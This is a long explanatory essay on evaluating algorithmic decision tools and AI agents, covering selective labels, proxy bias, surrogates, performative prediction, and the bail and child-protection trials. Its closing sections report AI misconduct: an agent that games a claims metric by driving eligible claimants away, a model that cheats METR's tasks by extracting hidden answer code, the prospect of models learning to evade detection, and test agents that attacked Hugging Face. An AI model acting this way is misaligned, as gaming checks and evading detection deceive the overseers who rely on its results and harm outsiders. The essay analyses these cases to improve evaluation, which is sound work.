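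The bail study's comparison of lenient and strict judges relies on data instead of guesses. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced this method as "contraction". It doesn't work where all the judges agree. If no judge ever releases a certain kind of defendant, there is no record of how such defendants behave when free. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the usual statistical corrections also fail here, because they assume that every case had a reasonable chance of producing a recorded outcome.

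An autonomous system can make the problem worse. Contraction relies on differences between lenient and strict judges, and these disappear when one program replaces many judges. If a program always refuses a certain kind of applicant, its mistakes about them are also never discovered. A lender can avoid this by approving a small random share of the people it would normally refuse and accepting the losses. Few courts would release defendants at random to improve their data, but randomised trials in courts and child protection have avoided part of the problem by varying the advice that officials see. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that high stakes make careful evaluation essential but also complicate it, because in these areas people so far trust only other people to decide.

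### Proxies

Even complete records can measure the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial programs to find patients who need extra help with complex illnesses. Their records don't include a measure of need, so one widely used program predicted each patient's health care costs instead. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied 49,618 patients at one academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black, as Sánchez reports. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. By industry estimates, health systems use tools of this kind to assess about 200 million Americans a year.

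The program went wrong because the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are equally ill. Suppose the system spends $1,000 per unit of illness on white patients and $800 on Black patients, and the program offers help to patients whose predicted costs exceed $9,000. A white patient then qualifies with just over 9 units of illness, but a Black patient needs more than 11.25.

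Testing the program's predictions against actual costs would not reveal this, because the program could predict costs perfectly and still overlook sick people. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues, against the common view, that additional information can make a prediction worse. For example, a patient who lives far from a hospital may cost less because she rarely gets there, although she is no healthier. A program given the distance will predict costs better but miss more sick people in remote places.

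The best remedy is to state the assumption that connects the proxy to the real outcome, and then to test it on people for whom both are known. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give a general form for inferences from machine learning scores:

M ∧ A → I

A measurement supports an inference only under certain assumptions. In the hospital's case, the program predicts costs well. To infer from this that it finds the sickest patients, we must assume that patients with equal costs are equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that this assumption was false because they also had evidence of patients' uncontrolled illnesses.

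The program's manufacturer confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of costs and chronic conditions. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports an 86% reduction in bias by one measure, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports 84%.

This repair was possible because someone had already recorded a better measure. Suppose the benefit office judges its fraud investigations by the money they recover. It has no record of honest claimants who withdrew because the letters frightened them, so it can't compare the money recovered with that harm. A system that chooses its own actions might learn that frightening letters raise its score.

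### Effects that take years

Some outcomes are easy to record but arrive too late for an evaluation to include them. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, compared similar defendants who came before stricter or more lenient bail judges. Release before trial made defendants less likely to be convicted, mainly because fewer pleaded guilty, and more likely to have a formal job several years later. An evaluator who counts only missed court dates leaves out both effects.

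She could wait, but by then the court may have replaced the program, and much else will have changed. Pretrial tools often arrive with other reforms, such as new prosecution policies, and Liu and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which of these changes reduced the number of people in jail.

Evaluators often settle for early results. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) reviewed 28 cases of AI in use and found that people repeatedly mistook short-term performance for lasting benefit. Teaching software, for instance, often helps pupils complete a task without improving what they remember later. Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend retesting people without the AI system's help after they have used it.

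A more formal method uses early results to estimate late ones. Suppose the benefit office wants to know whether a new decision rule will keep people housed for five years, but has only six months of data. Its old records show that 80% of claimants who had a home after six months also had one after five years, compared with 30% of those who didn't. The new rule raises the share with a home after six months from 70% to 80%. The office can then predict the share with a home after five years:

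- Old rule: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 65%
- New rule: 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 70%

Statisticians call the six-month result a surrogate. The prediction depends on a strong assumption, which they write as

P(Y | S, rule) = P(Y | S)

The surrogate, S, is whether someone has a home after six months, and the long-term outcome, Y, is whether she has one after five years. Among people with the same S, the chance of having a home after five years must not depend on which rule decided their claims. The rule can therefore affect Y only by changing S. Suppose instead that the new rule keeps people housed by giving them loans, and the debts later cost some of them their homes. If only 70% of those with a home at six months still have one after five years, the share with a home after five years under the new rule is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 62%, which is lower than under the old one. The old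 records must also still reflect current conditions. If rents have risen sharply since then, the 80% is out of date.

In medicine, this kind of inference has led to deaths. Doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported a randomised trial of two of these drugs in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. Of the 755 patients who took a drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

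Using several surrogates makes the assumption more plausible because they can cover more of the ways a decision affects someone's life. Athey, Chetty and colleagues tested this in *The Surrogate Index* (2019) on a job training programme in California. They used employment in the first six quarters to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, and came close to the true figure. The benefit office could add debt, health and income to its six-month measure. It should also follow some of its claimants for the full five years, since one success in job training doesn't show that the method works for housing.

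### Predictions that change what they predict

A lender who thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge her more interest, which makes it harder for her to repay. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction*. They measure a program's average error on the outcomes that occur when people act on its predictions:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

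Here θ is the program, Z is a person's data and outcome, and ℓ is the error. D(θ) is the population that results from using the program, so changing the program also changes the data it receives.

Suppose that in one group of borrowers 5% default if the lender charges its basic rate. For each percentage point of default risk that the program predicts, the lender raises its price, and another half a percent of the group defaults:

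actual default rate = 5% + 0.5 × predicted rate

If the program starts by predicting 20%, 15% of borrowers default. The lender retrains the program on this result, so it predicts 15%, and 12.5% default. After more rounds, both figures settle at 10%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, and they prove that repeated retraining reaches one if outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions and certain other conditions hold.

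At the stable point the prediction is exactly right on average, so the program would pass a test of whether people default at the rate it predicts. But half of the defaults happen only because the lender acted on the prediction. Choosing the program with the smallest error after people have reacted to it does not solve the problem either, because a program that made every borrower default could predict perfectly.

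Predictions can also become wrong when people get new help. If a court starts texting defendants reminders, more of them will turn up, and a program trained on older records will overestimate their risk of missing court. Raji and colleagues recommend predicting what would happen under each available action, such as with and without a reminder, instead of making one prediction that assumes past practice will continue.

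To measure a decision's effect, the evaluator needs to see outcomes under more than one action. The lender could offer its basic rate to a random share of the borrowers who would normally pay more. It would then find that 5% of them default, not 10%. This experiment measures how borrowers respond to their own interest rates. It may miss effects on the whole market, for example if other lenders refuse a person because one lender gave them a high risk score.

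### Disputed aims

For some decisions, people disagree about what a good outcome would be. The legal scholar Robert Mnookin described this problem in child custody cases in *Child-Custody Adjudication* (1975). A judge deciding what is best for a child must predict how the child will fare with each parent and decide what counts as faring well. The judge might care most about happiness, religious training, economic success or stability, and the law gives little help in choosing.

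Suppose a judge could watch both futures of a girl called Ella. With her mother, Ella is happier and has more friends. With her father, she does better at school and keeps close ties to her grandparents. Even with complete information about both futures, people may disagree about where Ella should live. A utilitarian narrows the dispute by counting only welfare, Ella's and everyone else's. But a utilitarian who thinks welfare is pleasure may choose the mother, while one who thinks it also includes knowledge may choose the father.

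*Artificial or intelligent?*, an article about using machine learning to select medical students, discusses a similar difficulty called "the criterion problem". People don't agree on what makes a good doctor, and even if they did, someone would still have to measure those qualities. More data can help measure them but can't establish which qualities a doctor should have.

Sentencing has several aims, including preventing crime, reforming offenders and giving them the punishment they deserve. If two sentencing rules were each applied to 1,000 similar offenders, rule A might result in 300 reoffending and a combined 2,000 years in prison, while rule B might result in 340 reoffending and 1,200 years. A utilitarian will ask whether preventing 40 people from reoffending is worth 800 more years of imprisonment, and what else the sentences do to offenders, their families and the public. Someone who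 believes in deserved punishment will also ask whether the sentences fit the crimes, which reoffending and prison time don't measure.

A program that predicts reoffending can easily hide this disagreement. *Judging facts, judging norms* notes that courts use factual predictions about reoffending to reach normative judgments about bail, sentencing and probation. If an evaluator scores the sentences by reoffending alone, she has adopted one aim of punishment and dropped the others, perhaps without noticing. Housing agencies face the same risk. The priority lists that Liu and colleagues describe draw in part on old distinctions between the "deserving" and undeserving poor, so a system that ranks families purely by medical need would pursue a different policy.

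The most an evaluator can do is report each result separately and look for options that are better by every standard in dispute. If a third rule led to less reoffending and less imprisonment than both A and B, and its sentences fitted the crimes at least as well, nearly everyone would prefer it. If there is no such option, somebody has to choose between the aims. Utilitarians can still add up the welfare effects from the separate results, though they may object that reporting them this way gives weight to aims they consider mistaken. People who reject utilitarianism can use the same figures.

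### Consequences that nobody can foresee

Even an evaluator with agreed aims and decades of data has to stop tracking consequences at some point. The philosopher James Lenman argues in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that most of the consequences of our actions come after any such point. He imagines a bandit who spares a pregnant woman's life many centuries ago in what is now Germany. Sparing her seems obviously good, but she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

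Ordinary decisions also affect who will exist. Suppose the benefit office pays David, the claimant about to miss his rent, on Monday instead of Thursday. He spends the week differently, and if he later has a child, it will probably be a different child from the one he would otherwise have had. That child may have descendants for thousands of years. The full effect of paying him early is

ΔW = V + H

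where V is the effect we can foresee, such as a rent payment made on time, and H is everything else. Lenman's claim is that H is usually so much larger than V that V is weak evidence about which action has the better consequences overall. If he is right, consequentialists can hardly ever tell whether an act was right.

The usual reply is that a decision-maker should go by expected value. We have no idea whether David's descendants would do more good if he were paid on Monday or on Thursday. For every way that paying him on Monday could lead to disaster, there is an equally likely way that paying him on Thursday could. So the expected value of H is zero, and the expected value of the whole decision is V.

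Lenman objects that ignorance is not evidence that two possibilities are equally likely. If it were, we could conclude that the chance of a tyrant among David's descendants is one half, just because there either will or won't be one. He adds that even if the hidden effects do cancel out, the effects we can foresee give us only a very weak reason for our choice. He compares this to choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings when all we know is that one would cause a dog to break its leg.

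Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts that nobody can know which act will turn out best. But she distinguishes simple cases, where the evidence about the hidden effects is symmetrical, from others. David's Monday and Thursday seem to be a simple case. She argues that equal probabilities are reasonable in such cases, even though a general rule of treating unknown possibilities as equally likely leads to absurdities. The dog's broken leg is then a small but good reason, because nothing else we know favours either plan.

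In complex cases, we have some reason to think the hidden effects favour one option and some reason to think they favour the other, and we can't tell how to weigh these reasons. One of Greaves's examples is donating to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, but they may also change the size of the population, which could be good or bad in many ways. These effects don't cancel out just because we are unsure about them.

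An evaluator usually judges a decision rule rather than a single act, but hidden effects average out only slowly over many decisions. Suppose each decision has a foreseeable benefit of 1 and independent hidden effects that are typically about 1,000 in either direction. After n decisions, the foreseeable benefit is n, while the hidden effects typically add up to about 1,000 × √n. For 10,000 decisions, that is a benefit of 10,000 against hidden effects of about 100,000. The two become equal only after a million decisions, and the true hidden effects may be far larger than 1,000 per decision. So the evaluator can't tell from a large number of decisions whether the rule had the better total result. She can still use them to estimate V, which is all she needs to compare expected values if the case is simple.

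Complex cases are a greater problem for a rule than for a single act. Whether the system or a caseworker decides David's claim will hardly affect public trust in government. If a whole country hands such claims to a system, people might trust officials more because decisions are faster and more consistent, or less because nobody can explain them. Caseworkers might lose skills that the country later needs, or have more time for difficult claimants. These effects are systematic, so we can't assume that they cancel out. We can measure some of them, for example by comparing regions that adopt the system in different years, but we can't use such a comparison to track them for a century.

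An evaluator can express the remaining uncertainty by using a range of expected values for H, the hidden effects, instead of a single number. Suppose the foreseeable benefit of a deployment is 50 units. If reasonable estimates of H run from −30 to +20, the total lies between 20 and 70, and the deployment looks good under every estimate. If they run from −80 to +60, the total lies between −30 and 110. In that case, more precise data on the foreseeable benefit would not settle whether the total is positive.

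The same uncertainty applies to leaving the decisions with caseworkers, so it gives no general reason to prefer caseworkers. Lenman concludes instead that people may have good reasons to care about the foreseeable effects of their actions, but that those reasons can't come from consequentialism. A utilitarian can resist this conclusion in simple cases, where the foreseeable effects determine the expected total. In complex cases, a utilitarian who counts only the foreseeable effects needs a further argument that the unforeseeable ones don't matter, and her estimate of V doesn't provide one.

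## Trials of decision tools in courts and child protection

The most direct way to estimate the foreseeable effects of a decision tool is to give it to officials in some cases, chosen at random, and withhold it in the rest. An accuracy test shows how well predictions match outcomes, but not whether officials decide differently when they see the predictions, or whether anyone is better off as a result. For example, a judge might ignore a very accurate tool, or might already have the information it provides.

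If only chance determines which cases get the tool, the two groups of cases are alike on average in every other way. The effect of access on any outcome Y is then a simple difference:

effect of access = average Y with the tool − average Y without it

The outcome Y can be the decision itself, such as whether a judge demands bail, or a later event, such as an injury to a child. Researchers have run trials of this kind in a Wisconsin court and a Colorado child protection agency. In both places, people made the final decisions with the tools as aids.

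### The Dane County trial

At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home on a signed promise to return to court or must first deposit money (cash bail). Some defendants pay and leave, so cash bail does not always mean jail.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment, one of the six pretrial tools with modest predictive scores. It uses age and criminal history to rate a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

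A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the ratings, the recommendation and the facts behind them if the number was even, and decided without the printout if it was odd. Prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

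The random assignment ran for 30 months. Imai and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 people whose first case fell in the first 12 months, and followed each of them for a year. Their counts give these rates:

| | Without the score (943 people) | With the score (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
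| Committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Chance could easily produce differences this small. The trial was also too small to rule out useful effects. For missed court dates, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.6 percentage points to a rise of 4.6.

The printouts influenced some of the judge's decisions, which matched the recommendation in about 75% of cases with the printouts and about 70% without them. Some of the changed decisions were stricter and others more lenient, so the share of defendants given cash bail stayed almost the same.

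Imai and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high ratings, while racial differences hardly changed. The judge released 79% of women without cash bail when not given the score and 84% when given it. The data included only 400 women, and chance could also explain a gap of that size.

### Comparing decisions when outcomes are missing

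Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same trial to test whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate. They counted a decision as an error if the judge released someone who then missed court, or demanded cash bail from someone who would have come to court anyway. The second kind of error can't be observed directly because of selective labels.

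Random assignment gets round this. Let S be the share of all defendants who would come to court if the judge released them on a promise. Each of these people either went home and came to court, which the records show, or faced unnecessary bail. Therefore

unnecessary bail = S − share released who came to court

Nobody knows S, but it should be about the same in both groups because chance formed them. Without the score, the judge released 487 of 943 defendants (51.64%) who then came to court. With it, the figure was 484 of 948 (51.05%). The change in unnecessary bail is

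(S − 51.05) − (S − 51.64) = +0.59 percentage points

S cancels out, so the researchers can calculate the change in unnecessary bail without knowing how much there was in either group. The other error, releasing someone who then misses court, can be counted directly from the records. Without the score, 23.12% of defendants were released and then missed court, compared with 23.31% with it, a rise of 0.19 points. The two errors combined rose by 0.78 points, with a 95% interval from about −6.6 to +8.1.

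The same calculation gives a fall of 1.7 points in errors about new crimes and a rise of 2.0 points in errors about violent crimes, but both intervals include zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues use more elaborate estimates and also conclude that the advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if the judge told a defendant about his high rating and this changed his behavior. The method also assumes that a printout in one case does not influence the judge's decision in the next. If the judge learned from the printouts and applied the lesson to odd-numbered cases, the trial would understate the score's effect.

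### Replacing the judge with the score

The judge made every decision in the trial, but the researchers knew what the score recommended in each case. Replacing the judge with the score would change only the decisions on which the two disagreed. They disagreed in 284 of the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the score. In 195 of these, the judge released a defendant for whom the score recommended cash bail, and the records show what the defendant did next. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail although the score recommended release on a signed promise, so it is unknown what the defendant would have done if released that way.

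This is enough to draw a conclusion about violent crime. By Imai and colleagues' count, 36 of the defendants whom the judge released in this group went on to commit one. Suppose, in the score's favour, that all 36 were among the 195, and that none of the 89 would have committed one. Following the score would then correct 36 missed cases and 89 unnecessary bails, but add 195 − 36 = 159 unnecessary bails:

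159 − 36 − 89 = 34 more errors

Even on the most favourable assumptions, then, the score makes more errors than the judge did in these cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate bounds of this kind from the full records and find that the score alone would do significantly worse than the judge, with or without advice, at predicting missed court dates and violent crimes. A large language model they tested on the cases also did worse than the judge.

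These results weight both errors equally, but Ben-Michael and colleagues' method also allows unequal weights. If a missed violent crime counts as 1 and an unnecessary bail as c, then in the score's best case, replacing the judge changes the total loss by −36 + c × (159 − 89), or −36 + 70c. In that case, the score is better than the judge when c is below 0.51, meaning that a missed violent crime is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary bail.

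The best case is unlikely. Suppose instead that 20 of the 195 committed a violent crime and that 5 of the 89 would have done so. The change is then −15 + 91c, and the score is better only if a missed violent crime is more than six times as bad. Many people would say it is, so they could accept every number in the study and still prefer the score. Using a different method, Imai and colleagues similarly conclude that the recommendations may be too severe unless new offences are considered bad enough.

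However, demanding bail from someone who would commit a crime does not always prevent the crime. Of the 238 defendants from whom the judge demanded cash bail without seeing a score, 58 missed court anyway. Imai and colleagues therefore separate defendants who would misbehave only if released on a promise from those who would misbehave under either decision. Cash bail can prevent harm only in the first group, and estimating that group's size takes stronger assumptions because nobody can observe the same person under both decisions. If cash bail prevented only half of the violent crimes in the last example, a violent crime would have to be at least twelve times as bad as an unnecessary bail for the score to be better.

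### A risk score for child protection

American child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year and can't visit every family. Grimon and Mills (2026, *Better Together?*) ran a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers discuss each report and decide, usually within minutes, whether to send an investigator. They send one for about 30% of reports.

The tool scores each child from 1 to 20 on the chance that the agency will place her in foster care within two years. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5%, and a score of 20 means a 48% chance. The prediction is based mostly on the household's history with the agency and does not use what the caller has just reported.

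From November 2020 to March 2022, a program randomly assigned households to have their scores visible or hidden, and families kept their assignment if someone reported them again. The analysis covers 4,681 children. Workers did not have to look at a visible score, but they wrote it down in 73% of cases.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child's first report. They counted six kinds of visit that doctors and researchers associate with abuse or neglect. The confidence intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

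| Visits per 100 children | Scores hidden | Change with scores | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 54.3 | −6.9 | −15.3 to +1.5 |
| Injuries | 16.6 | −3.4 | −7.1 to +0.3 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 13.7 | −1.6 | −4.9 to +1.7 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 | −6.9 to +0.1 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.2 to +0.2 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 to +0.5 |

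Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2%. All six estimates are in the same direction, although they aren't independent, since one visit can count towards several of them. Grimon and Mills combined the six into an equally weighted index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations. If the tool had no effect, a change at least this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time (p = 0.046).

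This is fairly good evidence of a benefit, but it depends on how the six outcomes are combined. The researchers registered the outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them. If they count each harmful visit once instead, the fall is 13% and chance is a more plausible explanation (p = 0.10). The most striking result, a 60% fall in the share of children with the worst 1% of index scores, comes from a test they had not registered.

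Coding mistakes also disrupted the random assignment. The researchers dropped 238 children as a result, and 80 children in the group with hidden scores later had visible ones. On the least favourable assumption about those 80, the effect on the index shrinks to 0.041 (p = 0.10). One check supports the main result. When the score failed to load for a family that should have had it, the children fared about as well as those whose scores the program hid.

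### How workers used the score

Workers who had scores did not investigate more families or send more investigators to children with high scores, but they seem to have chosen better among the reports on grounds other than the scores. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than those not investigated in the group without the tool. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the tool.

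In their notes, teams with scores more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often distinguished old problems from new ones. Grimon and Mills think the tool helped because it summarised a family's long history, which left workers more time to consider what had changed. The benefit came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

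A high score also isn't always a reason to investigate. In the previous year, investigators had already visited 30% of the children with the highest score, and another visit to them may add little. Workers who took this into account were in effect choosing cases by how much a visit would help, although the tool predicted only risk.

The effects by group are much less certain. Without the tool, harm was greater among girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families, and probably among Black children. The estimated gaps were 55% to 82% smaller with the tool, but none of these changes is statistically significant.

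The change in investigations was larger for Black children. Without the tool, Black children with low scores were 43 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with low scores. With the tool, the gap was about 2 points. But the study included only 170 Black children, and some comparisons rest on groups as small as 23. In the preregistered test, the reduction was smaller and could be due to chance. The trial gives some reason to doubt that this tool worsened disparities, though it can't rule that out for Black children.

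### What hospital records leave out

Hospital records miss emotional abuse, injuries for which nobody seeks treatment, and harm that the agency causes. An investigation can frighten a child, humiliate her parents, and end with the agency taking her away. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that investigations can be intrusive and traumatic. Yet in the theoretical model they use to explain their results, overestimating a child's risk wastes time and money but does not harm the child.

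Part of this omission cancels out in a comparison of outcomes with and without the tool. Both groups had about the same number of investigations, so the harm from investigations was also about the same, unless the tool directed investigators to families who suffer more from a visit.

The uncertainty about removals from home is more serious. Without the tool, the agency removed 3.5% of the children at least once. The tool's estimated effect is a rise of 0.3 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 1.2 to a rise of 1.7. At the upper end, the agency would remove 1.7 more children per 100, while the best estimate for injuries is 3.4 fewer hospital admissions per 100. If all those extra removals were mistakes, and a mistaken removal is more than twice as bad as an injury that needs hospital treatment, they would outweigh the benefit of fewer injuries. That combination is unlikely, but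 the trial was too small to exclude it, and a mistaken removal is among the worst things an agency can do to a family.

### Why the results may differ

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the judicial evidence and concluded that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The Dane County result is therefore typical for a court. They also note that judges often override the tools, and that researchers know little about when overriding improves a decision. A judge may also consider factors other than risk, such as deterrence.

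Differences between the two tools may explain why the Colorado tool seems to have helped more. It condensed hundreds of details that workers would otherwise have had to look up one by one, while the Wisconsin tool condensed a short list of facts that a judge can read in a few minutes. The Colorado workers also knew that the score did not take the new report into account, so assessing that report was clearly their job. In Wisconsin, the recommendation covered the same decision that the judge had to make, and it was usually stricter when the two disagreed.

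The decision-makers also differed. About 170 workers took part in Colorado and decided in groups. The Wisconsin trial, as Grimon and Mills point out, evaluated only one judge, and another judge might have made better use of the score. No one has varied these features at random, so all these explanations are guesses.

There may also be no real difference between the effects in the two trials. The Colorado tool improved the harm index by 0.05 standard deviations, which would correspond to a fall of about 2.3 percentage points in missed court dates in Wisconsin. The interval for the Wisconsin estimate includes a fall of 3.6 points, so the court trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one in child protection.

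### From a decision aid to an autonomous system

Both trials randomised whether people could consult a decision tool, so any claim about what would happen if the tool decided alone is an inference.

Grimon and Mills make such an inference by supposing that the agency investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They start with the children whose scores the workers could not see. Where the workers' decision matched this rule, the researchers use the real outcome. If the workers investigated a child outside the top 30%, the researchers assume that she would have been no worse off without an investigation, which favours the score. If the workers did not investigate a child in the top 30%, the researchers try a range of values for how much an investigation would have helped.

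Unless investigations help children implausibly much, workers with scores did slightly better than the score alone, but the difference is well within the margin of error. For children's health, this estimate is too uncertain to support the abstract's claim that workers and the tool together would outperform automation. The method also can't show whether the score alone would beat workers without it, because the favourable assumptions guarantee that the score does at least as well. There is clearer evidence that following the score alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than unaided workers did.

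Ben-Michael and colleagues' bounds need fewer assumptions, because the judge released most defendants and the records show what those defendants did. Researchers can also use the bounds to test a program that did not exist during the trial, if they can run it on the old cases. But the bounds measure whether a decision matches how a defendant would behave on release, not whether the decision left anyone better off.

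A disappointing decision aid might still make a good autonomous system, since officials may ignore sound advice. But this argument doesn't apply to the Wisconsin score, which did worse than the judge when both types of error counted equally. The success in Colorado doesn't support automation either, because the benefit seems to have come from workers who used the score without following it.

Neither tool was designed to decide alone. Colorado law requires an investigation of some reports regardless of the family's history, and forbids one when the allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect, so a system meant to decide alone would have to read the new report. To test such a system directly, an agency would have to let it make the final decision in a random share of cases, which Colorado law ruled out.

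## Judging AI agents by the results they deliver

An AI agent is a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal. An agent asked to fix a fault in a company's website decides which files to open, what to change and when the job is done. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, point out that many such systems take actions nobody defined in advance. At the lower levels of autonomy they describe, people decide what the program can do and it only chooses between options. At the highest level, the agent writes and runs new code. An agent with that much freedom makes independent decisions even if its goal is as narrow as passing a test.

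Developers often score agents only by whether they reach the goal. Utilitarians also judge by results, but they count everything that happens to anyone because the agent acted, not only the result that someone decided to check.

Suppose the benefit office tells an agent to clear its backlog and scores it by the number of claims it closes. The agent closes 900 claims in a week, when caseworkers would have closed 600. But it closed 200 of the 900 by asking for one document after another until claimants who qualified gave up. If a properly decided claim is worth 5 units of welfare, and driving away someone who qualifies costs 20, the totals are:

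- Agent: 700 × 5 − 200 × 20 = −500
- Caseworkers: 600 × 5 = 3,000

The agent leaves claimants worse off than if nobody had worked on the backlog that week, even though it is 50% better than the caseworkers by the office's score.

### Why developers score the result

Results are quick to score. A computer can test a thousand short programs in minutes, whereas a person might need a day to read everything that one agent did on a long task. The scores are also easy to compare, because two agents, or an agent and a person, can attempt the same task and be checked in the same way. And a result score doesn't penalise an agent for using an unfamiliar method, which a utilitarian wouldn't object to if it harmed nobody. A grader who marked each step by how a human programmer would have done it might fail a better method.

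Most of these advantages depend on checks that a computer can run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are available. Developers also use these checks in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may therefore not extend to work that is harder to verify.

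Tests from November 2026 support this warning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR had added tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead its general index of capabilities.

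### Cheating and the length of tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A simple curve of this type is

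P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, and k determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because the chance is 1/2 when t equals h, whatever k is.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in this way. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such runs:

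| A cheating run counts as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards it) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| A success | over 270 hours | none given |

A small invented example produces the same pattern. A model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. With k set to 1, the formula gives h = t × P / (1 − P):

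- Cheating is failure: P = 4/10, so h = 16 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 10.7 hours
- Cheating runs discarded: P = 4/6, so h = 16 × 0.67 / 0.33 = 32 hours
- Cheating is success: P = 8/10, so h = 16 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 64 hours

METR considers none of its three figures robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the two higher figures are far outside that range. Discarding the cheating runs also removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which makes the confidence interval very wide. The lowest figure is within the range, but its confidence interval extends to 40 hours, and it relies on METR having detected the cheating. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

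Someone who wants working software should count a cheating run as a failure, because it delivers nothing she can use. It may be worse than an open failure if she doesn't notice the cheating. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, so the 11.3-hour estimate, which counts cheating as failure, could understate its ability. Discarding the cheating runs avoids that problem only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats mostly when a task is too hard for it, the resulting estimate of 71 hours is too high.

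METR had to judge the model on other evidence. It concluded from benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that this review didn't change its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR finds it partly reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour. METR might worry more about a later model that showed much less cheating, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

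### The attack on Hugging Face

Cheating on a test mainly misleads the people who run it, but it can also affect outsiders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for METR, spending a total of six days at OpenAI, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

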